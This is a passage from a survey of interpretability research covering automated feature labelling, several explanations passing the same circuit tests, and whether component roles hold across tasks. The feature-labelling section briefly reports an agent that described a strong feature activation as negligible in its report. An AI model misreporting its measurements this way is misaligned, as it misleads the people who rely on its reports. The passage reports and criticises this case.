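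The ranking changed when Khan and colleagues tested three of the models on an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B. Each model described ten components that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. Gemini often described a component as causing the answer because the component's output resembled the answer, even when interventions showed little effect.

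### Agents that revise feature labels

Other agents test labels for SAE features. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose four labels for a feature, write texts that should activate it, and revise the labels after seeing the results. One existing label read "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, so it narrowed the label to "can't".

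Across 120 features from three models, texts written from SAGE's labels activated the intended feature 59% of the time on average, compared with 30% for labels from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. The score for predicting activations on other texts improved much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on the test that most resembles how the SAGE agent revises its labels.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compares original and revised labels in a way that favours revision. Its agent writes a one-shot label and revises it up to four times, and the version that scores best across seven measures wins. A revised label won for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revised labels and one original, a revised label would win 80% of the time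 even if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it, so the win rates don't show that revision helps.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write three labels per feature: what activates it, what amplifying it promotes, and how the two are related. The agent gets up to ten rounds to improve any label that fails its test. On 100 features, its input labels scored 91%, compared with 78% for SAGE, and its output labels scored 67%, compared with 28% for the TokenChange method. The agent uses these same scores to revise its labels, which probably explains some of its lead.

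The input and output labels had different meanings for 71% of the 215 features where both labels passed. For example, one feature responds to tourism but promotes particular destinations, such as Malibu. The researchers found a sensible link between the two meanings in most of these cases.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these studies and reverses the task. An agent receives a label, such as "Portuguese", and has to find the matching feature among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark tested ten agents on 20 concepts, including agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6. The best score for telling texts about the concept from similar texts was 92.9, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the expert features 57.8. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for the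 agents' features but used a preset strength for the experts', which may explain some of that gap. Neither result shows how well these models would label the components of a circuit.

Some of the agents designed good tests. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate for "cat" after finding that it fired more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about cats. But the same model chose a "Portuguese" feature that fired more strongly on the English translation of a test sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that fired strongly on a medical history with no symptoms, and described the response as negligible in its report. Readers can catch mistakes like these only if the agents' measurements are published with their labels.

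## Can several different explanations pass the same tests?

An analyst can run every test correctly and still find that several explanations pass. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria for judging explanations.

Suppose a taxi meter charges for both distance and time, and a passenger tries to work out the two rates from old receipts. Every trip was at 30 km/h, so each kilometre took two minutes, and every fare came to €3 per kilometre. If $p$ is the price per kilometre and $q$ the price per minute, the receipts show only that $p+2q=3$. Rates of €3 per kilometre and €0 per minute fit, but so do €1 and €1, or €0 and €1.50. More receipts from trips at the same speed would not distinguish between these rates, but a 5 km trip that took 20 minutes would, because it would cost €15, €25 or €30 respectively. The passenger could also assume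 that the meter charges only for distance, but then the answer depends on that assumption being right.

The passenger can still predict the fare for any trip at 30 km/h, because all the candidate rates give the same fare for those trips. Similarly, different explanations of a network can make the same predictions for every input an analyst tries, even though they assign different functions to its parts.

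In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether different explanations could pass the same tests in networks trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two strategies Méloux's team tried. When the team looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found several circuits with no errors and several valid interpretations of each. When they proposed an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

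### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of its inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). The network has four hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

It computes $y=h_1+h_2+h_3-2h_4$ and answers "yes" if $y$ is above 0.5.

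| Input $(a,b)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Suppose a circuit passes if it gives all four right answers when the other neurons are set to zero. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six pass: $\{h_1,h_2\}$, $\{h_3,h_4\}$, $\{h_1,h_2,h_4\}$, $\{h_1,h_3,h_4\}$, $\{h_2,h_3,h_4\}$ and all four together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and $\{h_3,h_4\}$, which have no neuron in common.

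The pairs also suggest different algorithms. With $h_1$ and $h_2$, the network checks for "$a$ but not $b$" and for "$b$ but not $a$", and outputs "yes" if either holds. With $h_3$ and $h_4$, it checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are.

After choosing the pair $\{h_1,h_2\}$, the analyst still has to say how the output combines the two neurons. "Or" fits all four inputs, and so does "exclusive or", because the two differ only when both neurons are active and no input activates both. An interchange intervention can decide between them by taking $h_1$ from the run on (1, 0) and $h_2$ from the run on (0, 1), which makes both neurons 1. The circuit then outputs "yes", so "or" is right.

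That swap determines what one circuit's output means, but not which circuit to choose. Suppose the analyst also requires the network to fail when the circuit is removed. Both pairs fail this test, because the network still works with the other pair, but the four larger sets all pass. Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness test, which covers every subset of the circuit, leaves only one explanation, but it is the set of all four neurons, which omits nothing.

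### Which further tests break the tie

The "Which Circuit is it?" series of blog posts also uses a sequence of tests to compare subcircuits that initially tie. Its main example is a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, in which several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or using inputs far outside the training range, did not clearly separate the two best subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44. Changing the activations of neurons inside the subcircuits slightly favoured number 34.

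The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats each subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. It combines activations from a clean run and a corrupted run in four ways.

| Test | What the experimenter copies | A good subcircuit's result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The clean subcircuit into the corrupted run | The behaviour returns |
| Necessity | The corrupted subcircuit into the clean run | The behaviour disappears |
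| Completeness | The clean environment into the corrupted run | The behaviour does not return |
| Independence | The corrupted environment into the clean run | The behaviour remains |

The tests for necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted subcircuit with a clean environment, but their results can differ because the copied activations stay fixed while the other activations respond to them. The results of the sufficiency and independence tests can differ for the same reason.

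Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only subcircuit 34 had the highest score on both completeness and independence, so the candidates differed in the effect of the parts they left out.

But "number 34" specifies only which neurons to keep. An analyst can also keep or cut the connections between them, and the versions with different connections all had the same scores. Some were not simplified versions of one another. The tests therefore supported a claim about which neurons matter, but not about how information passes between them. This result comes from one tiny network with four inputs, so it doesn't show that completeness and independence will usually single out one explanation.

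### Maps that fit any algorithm

The ties so far concern which parts to include. In causal abstraction, where the analyst matches an algorithm's variables to a network's activations, the map between the two can create ties of its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

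1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network's layers have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the input can always be recovered from the activations. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the input, compute any variable the analyst chooses, and put the result in a separate slot. Under the third assumption, the map can also turn any combination of slot values back into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

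One hypothesis about the network that adds three numbers is that it stores $x_1+x_2$. For the input [1, 3, 5], the map puts 4 in a slot for this variable and keeps the rest of the information elsewhere. Replacing the slot's value with the one from [4, 5, 6] changes the 4 to 9. The map then translates the result into an activation for which the network outputs 14, as predicted. If the hypothesis is instead that the network stores only $x_1$, a different map can translate the swapped result into an activation for which the network outputs 12, as that hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses get a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) because the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

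Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data, so they trained maps of increasing complexity. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike in being equal or unequal: $(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)$. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the scores for the variables $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$ fell substantially in the network's third layer. That drop could be evidence about where the network stores the variables, but it disappeared with nonlinear maps, which scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex map still scored over 80% on an untrained version of the network.

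They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, using an algorithm whose only variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem, which assumes a network that can do it.

Even the nonlinear map stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores $x_1$ itself in the equality task, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough. The map for IOI failed on the test sentences when they used different names from the training sentences. Its perfect score had depended on the same names appearing in training, so new sentences alone were not a hard enough test.

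Restricting the map to linear functions prevents it from looking up each input and computing the answer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. A high linear score is therefore more informative than a high nonlinear one. But the linear map sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it can also learn some of the task.

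Researchers usually justify the restriction to linear maps with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions in their activations. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this hypothesis because the linear scores tracked training, but say they cannot turn that intuition into an argument. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. The lack of such a finding in language models gives some support for linear maps, but the support would be stronger if most searches had not used linear maps.

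An analyst with independent reason to expect a linear code can use a linear map and say so. Without such a reason, a good fit shows only that some map of the chosen kind exists. Trying the map on new names, or on a random network, at least shows how much of the score comes from the map itself.

### Many circuits in one language model

In a language model, nobody can list every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They trained a score $l_e$ for each edge $e$ of GPT-2's graph, which determines the probability $\sigma(l_e)$ of keeping it. The search rewards accuracy, small size and failure of the model when the circuit is removed. After finding one circuit $R$, they added a penalty for reusing its edges:

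$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. Each circuit had to do the task with all other edges set to zero, and they call a circuit that can do this a sheaf.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges each chose the right name every time. Removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5 to 11%.

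Two random sets of edges the same sizes as the IOI circuits, drawn from about 32,500 edges, would share about 46. The IOI circuits shared twice as many, although Chen and colleagues say that such overlaps are close to chance. The evidence for a common core is stronger across 20 runs. All 20 circuits found with the penalty had 11 edges in common, while 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have none. Those 11 edges alone scored over 90% on the task.

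The circuits vary even without the penalty. Twenty runs without it, from different random starting points, had only 20 edges in common. Another search method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Changing only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer produced circuits that had 174 edges in common, out of 608 that appeared in at least one of them.

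Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a theorem in which the model's output is approximately a sum of contributions from edges. Suppose six edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the logit difference, and a circuit needs a total of 7. The pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} each reach that total, and they have no edges in common. The number of possible sets grows so fast with the number of edges that many sets will have nearly the same total. If this is the reason, the circuits may be different selections from one large sum rather than rival mechanisms.

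A selected circuit can depart far from the model's normal method. The researchers extracted a chain of three edges from the 11 shared ones, and it scores 86.7% alone. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had labelled head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the correct name.

That label suggests how the chain might produce the right answer. The chain leaves out the routes into the head's queries and keys, so the head can't attend selectively and should average over all positions equally. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, a head that lowers the logit of every name it reads will lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. On this reading, the three edges solve the task by counting names, whereas in the full model the head attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the right answer.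 The circuit passes the sufficiency test, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the full model uses the same method.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Running a circuit with more than 95% of the edges set to zero doesn't show this, because the model never operates in that state. They also report that no single edge in the three-edge chain is necessary. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because removing one edge should already break the chain.

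Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, started with only 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", Qwen3-1.7B answered "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this kind of patch made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

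Changing the preference rarely required all twelve neurons. Four were enough for the Lion King question in Qwen, and one was enough for some questions in the other two models. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

Most of these ties seem to depend on how close the model was to changing its answer. When the right answer led by less than 4 logits, 13 of 15 questions had such separate subsets, compared with 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is tentative. But the pattern makes sense if the neurons' effects roughly add up, as they did here, because a few contributions are then enough to overcome a small lead, and many combinations will work.

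### When a tie undermines a label

If two circuits carry out the same computation, equal test scores are only weak evidence against their labels. Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether different circuits carry out the same computation. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixture of all four as a fifth condition. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

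The circuits for rare and common words showed a real difference, which might suggest labels such as "rare-word copying circuit", but it was small compared with the difference between repeated runs. In the largest model, circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits for different bands by 36.6%.

To find out whether edges found in only one condition did anything special for it, the researchers added them to the edges found in all five. They then compared the gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition with the gain on the others:

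$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

If the edges were specialised, this ratio would be far below 1. It was 0.97 in the largest model, with gains of 0.733 and 0.756, and lowest in the smallest model, at 0.81. Edges that appeared only in the rare-word circuits helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones.

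These results also help interpret the small overlap that Chen and colleagues found. Edges present in all five conditions gave only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding those present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was unstable. Requiring an edge to appear in every run can therefore make a shared mechanism look much smaller than it is.

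Makou and colleagues also copied activations at the final position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the computation is the same, because once the final position holds the answer, copying its activations would transfer the answer however the model had found it.

To check that their test could detect specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the test then detected the difference. For the Pythia models, the test could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and it did not check for specialised features within a component or at particular token positions.

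Redundancy undermines a claim that one set of parts is the only mechanism or that each part is indispensable. A circuit can therefore keep the label "copying circuit" but not "the copying circuit for rare words". Similarly, a head can deserve the label "induction head" even if the model could do without it, or if another search would connect it differently.

A tie between explanations is more serious when they assign different functions to the same part. Yavuz found such a case in Qwen3-0.6B when the model had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. An analyst could reasonably have labelled these neurons as carrying the capital's identity.

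The results fit just as well if the neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer any such question. To distinguish the two explanations, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals. If the neurons carried the identity of the capital, the swap should have reduced the right answer's lead, but it had almost no effect. The neurons matter to the task, but nothing suggests that they carry the answer.

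## Does a component keep its role when the task changes?

Researchers usually label a component from its behaviour on one task, but the component also runs on all the other text the model processes. In text without names, a "negative name mover" might do nothing, act on other words as it does on names, or do something unrelated.

A head always produces the same output for the same input, but a short description that fits its behaviour on one task may not fit it on another. The table gives three possibilities, with invented examples.

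| Possibility | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| One role everywhere | A head looks at the previous token in stories, code and sums | The same measurements give the same results on every task and on ordinary text |
| One general operation that looks different in each task | A head lowers the logit of any word the model is about to repeat, which helps only when the repetition is wrong | A rule written from some tasks predicts what the head does on others |
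| Different roles in different contexts | A head copies names in stories and marks carries in sums | Nothing shorter than a list of tasks predicts what the head does |

An attention head that helps with one task and hurts another may still be performing the same general operation in both. A description of that operation has to predict what the head does on new tasks, because joining two task-specific descriptions with "or" would also fit the original results. A description of what the head writes may hold across tasks even when a description of its effect does not, because later layers can respond differently to the same output.

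### Heads that lower the right answer

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two "negative name movers", lowers the logit of the correct name in IOI sentences. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied the head on ordinary text and replaced the label with a more general one, "copy suppression". If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. Wang (2026) notes in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that this corrects overconfident predictions from earlier components and so improves the model's overall calibration.

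The IOI result is a special case of the head's general operation. The name movers promote "Mary", which has already occurred, so the head lowers its logit. The label "negative name mover" was accurate for IOI sentences but too narrow, because the operation applies to other words too. The general label also explains the head's part in self-repair, which the old label did not predict.

Wang also found heads that lower the model's score for the right answer, among heads that respond to examples in a prompt. The work builds on function vectors. A function vector combines the average outputs of several heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, and inserting it into a model can make the model do the task without examples. Wang gave three Pythia models prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The answer is A because the hidden rule assigns A to pairs that add up to more than 7. Wang tested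 each model on two families of rules, which gave six combinations of model and task.

To assign roles, Wang changed the rule behind the examples and measured how much of the resulting change in the output came directly from each head. Wang called a head a "writer" if it pushed towards the right answer by at least 5% of the total change, and a "canceller" if it pushed away from it by at least 5%. In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, ablating the writers lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25, and ablating the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Ablating both groups together had almost no effect, so testing all these heads at once would have made them look unimportant.

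Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations. But the models could barely do these two-answer tasks before the ablation, scoring between 54.6% and 60.8%.

The groups kept their opposing effects when Wang swapped one family of rules for the other. On antonyms, however, ablating one group of cancellers lowered the right word's logit by 1.56, which means the group supported the right answer on that task. On country capitals, the same group again worked against the right answer.

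Copy suppression alone doesn't explain this pattern. Both possible answers to the number problems appear among the examples, so a copy-suppressing head could lower the right one. The right antonym or capital would not normally appear there, yet the group supported the right antonym and opposed the right capital. Part of the change may come from the measurement, since Wang compared two answers on the number problems but tracked only the right word's logit on the vocabulary tasks. For now, "canceller" describes these heads only on the number problems and perhaps on capitals.

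### The same heads, a different fact

Tasks usually differ in their wording as well as in what they ask, so a head may behave differently just because it reads different words. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept almost all the text the same across two tasks. Each prompt states whether each of three connections in a small graph is present: A→B, B→C and A→C. One question asks whether A→B and B→C are both present, forming a path. The other asks whether the direct connection A→C is present. If the path exists but the direct connection doesn't, the two questions have opposite answers, even though the stated facts are the same.

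In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers chose three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and a later point in the residual stream. They measured each site's influence on later sites and its importance for the answer:

$$I_{ij}=\frac{z_j^+-z_j^-}{2\delta},\qquad P_i=m-m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

To measure influence, they push head $i$'s output forwards and backwards by $\delta$ = 2 standard deviations along a direction that separates the two questions, and record a later site's position $z_j$ along the direction that separates them at that site. If $z_j$ is 0.06 after the forward push and 0.02 after the backward one, the influence is the difference divided by the 4 standard deviations between the pushes, or 0.04/4 = 0.01. For importance, $m$ is the logit difference, and $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is its value after mean ablation of the site.

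In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-connection question raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and lowered H1's influence on the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346. To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated each model's six influence values as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two questions. They did the same with the four importance values. The angle was larger for influence than for importance in all four models compared, by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B but by less than one degree in Falcon-H1-7B.

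This doesn't show that the heads' influence changes more than their importance. The residual-stream site accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length, so the vector's direction could barely change, whatever the heads did. When only the heads were included, the influence vector changed direction more in two models and the importance vector did in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

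In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's internal activity instead of the question. They calculated the average difference in activations between two simpler questions, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. They used graphs for which both questions had the same answer, so that the difference would not favour either answer. They then added this difference to the residual stream before layer 12 when the written question asked about Fact 1, and subtracted it when the question asked about Fact 2.

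After the edit, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the two answers agreed. Random edits of the same size changed no answers. The table shows how strongly two heads responded to each fact before and after the edit, when the written question asked about Fact 1. Response strength is the average squared change in a head's output when one fact changes.

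| Model and head | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

The label "responds to Fact 1" would be correct before the edit but wrong after it. Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a component's role depends on the model's internal task state. But the label "responds to the fact the model is searching for" fits both columns of results, so the table is equally good evidence that the component performs one general operation.

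The label also shouldn't suggest that H2 or H3 controls the answer, because restoring either head's unedited output reversed only 0.6 to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

A further experiment comes closer to showing a change of role. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked the models whether two connections were both present. They then changed H2's output to represent adding one connection, making the same change whether the other connection was present or absent. When the other connection was present, the added one could decide the answer, and H3's average squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when the other was absent. This means the typical response was about 18% larger in Gemma and 24% larger in Qwen. In Gemma, the increase came from only one of the two connections, and the controlled effect for the other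 was slightly negative.

### Predicting one head's response from another's

If H3's response to H2 depends on context, measurements from the right context should predict it better. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with response maps. Suppose a push changes H2's output by $a$ and H3's output by $b$. For a new change $d$ at H2, the map predicts that H3 will change by

$$\frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,b$$

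If $a$ = (2, 0), $b$ = (1, 3) and $d$ = (1, 4), then $d$ contains half of the original push $a$, so the prediction is half of $b$, or (0.5, 1.5). The rest of $d$ lies in a direction that the push didn't test, so the map doesn't use it. The researchers averaged two such maps, one for each push direction.

For each prompt, the researchers built one map before the activation edit and another after it. They then replaced H2's output with the output it would have had if one fact were different, and predicted the resulting change in H3. The table compares the map for the current context with the average of the two maps.

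| Mean squared error | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting no change in H3 | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current context | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the current map instead of the average reduces the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen, and both reductions are statistically clear. Compared with predicting no change, the current map reduces the error by 82% in Gemma and 19% in Qwen. So in Gemma, but not in Qwen, the current map captures most of what passes from H2 to H3, and the context makes a large difference.

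The small figure for Qwen could mean that context matters little to this pair of heads. It could also mean that two push directions miss most of what H3 responds to, and so the map is too poor to reveal the effect of context. The gap remained after fine-tuning, with reductions of 50.9% for Gemma and 2.2% for Qwen. The experiment is therefore good evidence of context-dependence for one pair of heads in Gemma, but weak evidence for the pair in Qwen. Each prediction also needed measurements from the same prompt, so the maps don't yet show how the heads will behave on a new prompt.

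### What different tasks have in common

When two tasks use the same components, researchers have often inferred that the tasks share an algorithm. In GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit and the circuit for naming an object's colour share 78% of their attention heads. Li and Subramani argue that two tasks can also share components because every task needs them. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science exam questions.

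They first measured whether a circuit is consistent from one example of a task to the next. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores, $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the components that appear in at least half of these sets, and

$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Reuse is the share of components in an example's circuit that also belong to the task's circuit, so it is 90% if 18 of 20 components do. With EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, median reuse was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP layers but 3.9% for individual neurons. Circuits of heads and MLP layers are therefore stable across examples of a task, even though they are not specific to that task.

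Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the model has so few MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP layers, and the model has only 26 MLP layers. If two circuits each include 22 of these layers, they must share at least 18, whatever the tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the heads look from the end of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

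- Head 4.10 places 76% of its attention on the marker that begins the text, a common pattern called an attention sink.
- Head 15.18 places 74% on the body of the prompt, often on the tokens that matter for the task. The digits get 34% in addition, and the names get 47% in IOI.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the body, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do.

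Head 4.10 thus seems to attend the same way in every task, while head 15.18 may perform a general operation that selects different tokens in each one. But attention patterns don't show what the heads write. "Attends to task-relevant tokens" is a reasonable label for head 15.18, but the label "retrieves the operands" would need further tests.

Components that recur across a task's examples may not perform the computation that defines the task. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 SAE features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each example's own most important features instead cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

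Overlap is better evidence of a shared role when removing the same components has the same effect in each task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this for contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse words from earlier in the prompt even when those words don't answer the question. For example, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. Earlier researchers had found heads whose ablation reduces this tendency and argued that these heads are largely specific to one relation, such as country to capital.

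For each of 19 relations, Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They then tested each set on the other relations. Ablating relation-specific heads should help only on their own relation, while ablating fully general heads should help equally on all 19. Ablating a mixture should help most on its own relation, less on related ones and least on unrelated ones.

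The results are consistent with each set of heads having a role that is partly specific to its own relation and partly general. Ablating a set raised the right answer's logit relative to the distractor's by an average of 4.72 on the set's own relation, 3.16 on related relations and 2.80 on unrelated ones. Ablating random sets of heads did not improve this difference.

A single set found from a mixture of all the relations worked about as well as the specialised sets. It shared an average of 33 heads with each specialised set, compared with the 6 expected for random sets. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of its 80 heads appear in at least one specialised set, but this is weaker evidence because about 63 would appear in at least one of 19 random sets. The main findings held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

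Ablating the shared set also did less harm than ablating the specialised set for capitals. On prompts without a distractor, Llama had the right answer among its top three words 82.9% of the time before ablation, 84.1% after ablation of the shared set, and 72.3% after ablation of the specialised set. Some heads in the specialised set probably help the model complete ordinary sentences.

These experiments support a label for the shared set of heads, such as "promotes answers copied from earlier parallel sentences", but they don't show that each head in the set has that role. On average, the ablations also left the right answer further ahead than it had been without the distractor, so they did more than cancel the distractor's effect. When the researchers instead replaced the heads' outputs with those from the prompt without the distractor, the right answer regained 60% of its lost lead.

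### How much a role varies within one task

A change of role between tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how much the measured role varies on a single task. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates to help the model predict the right text. It fits the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure to keep heads and once with slight pressure to remove them.

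| Role | Gate under pressure to keep heads | Gate under pressure to remove heads |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 |

The procedure was repeated ten times for each task. On syntax problems in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of the heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% were facilitating in all ten. Interfering heads were also inconsistent, with 59.2% of heads interfering in at least one run and none in all ten. These two shares add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads received both labels on the same task. Roles were more stable in mathematics, where 18 to 38% of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in every run.

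Redundancy can make a head's label vary between runs. If either of two heads can do a job, one run may keep the first and label the second irrelevant, while another run does the opposite. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal what a head computes. If a head is labeled "facilitating" in one task and "interfering" in another after only one run per task, the difference may have nothing to do with the tasks.

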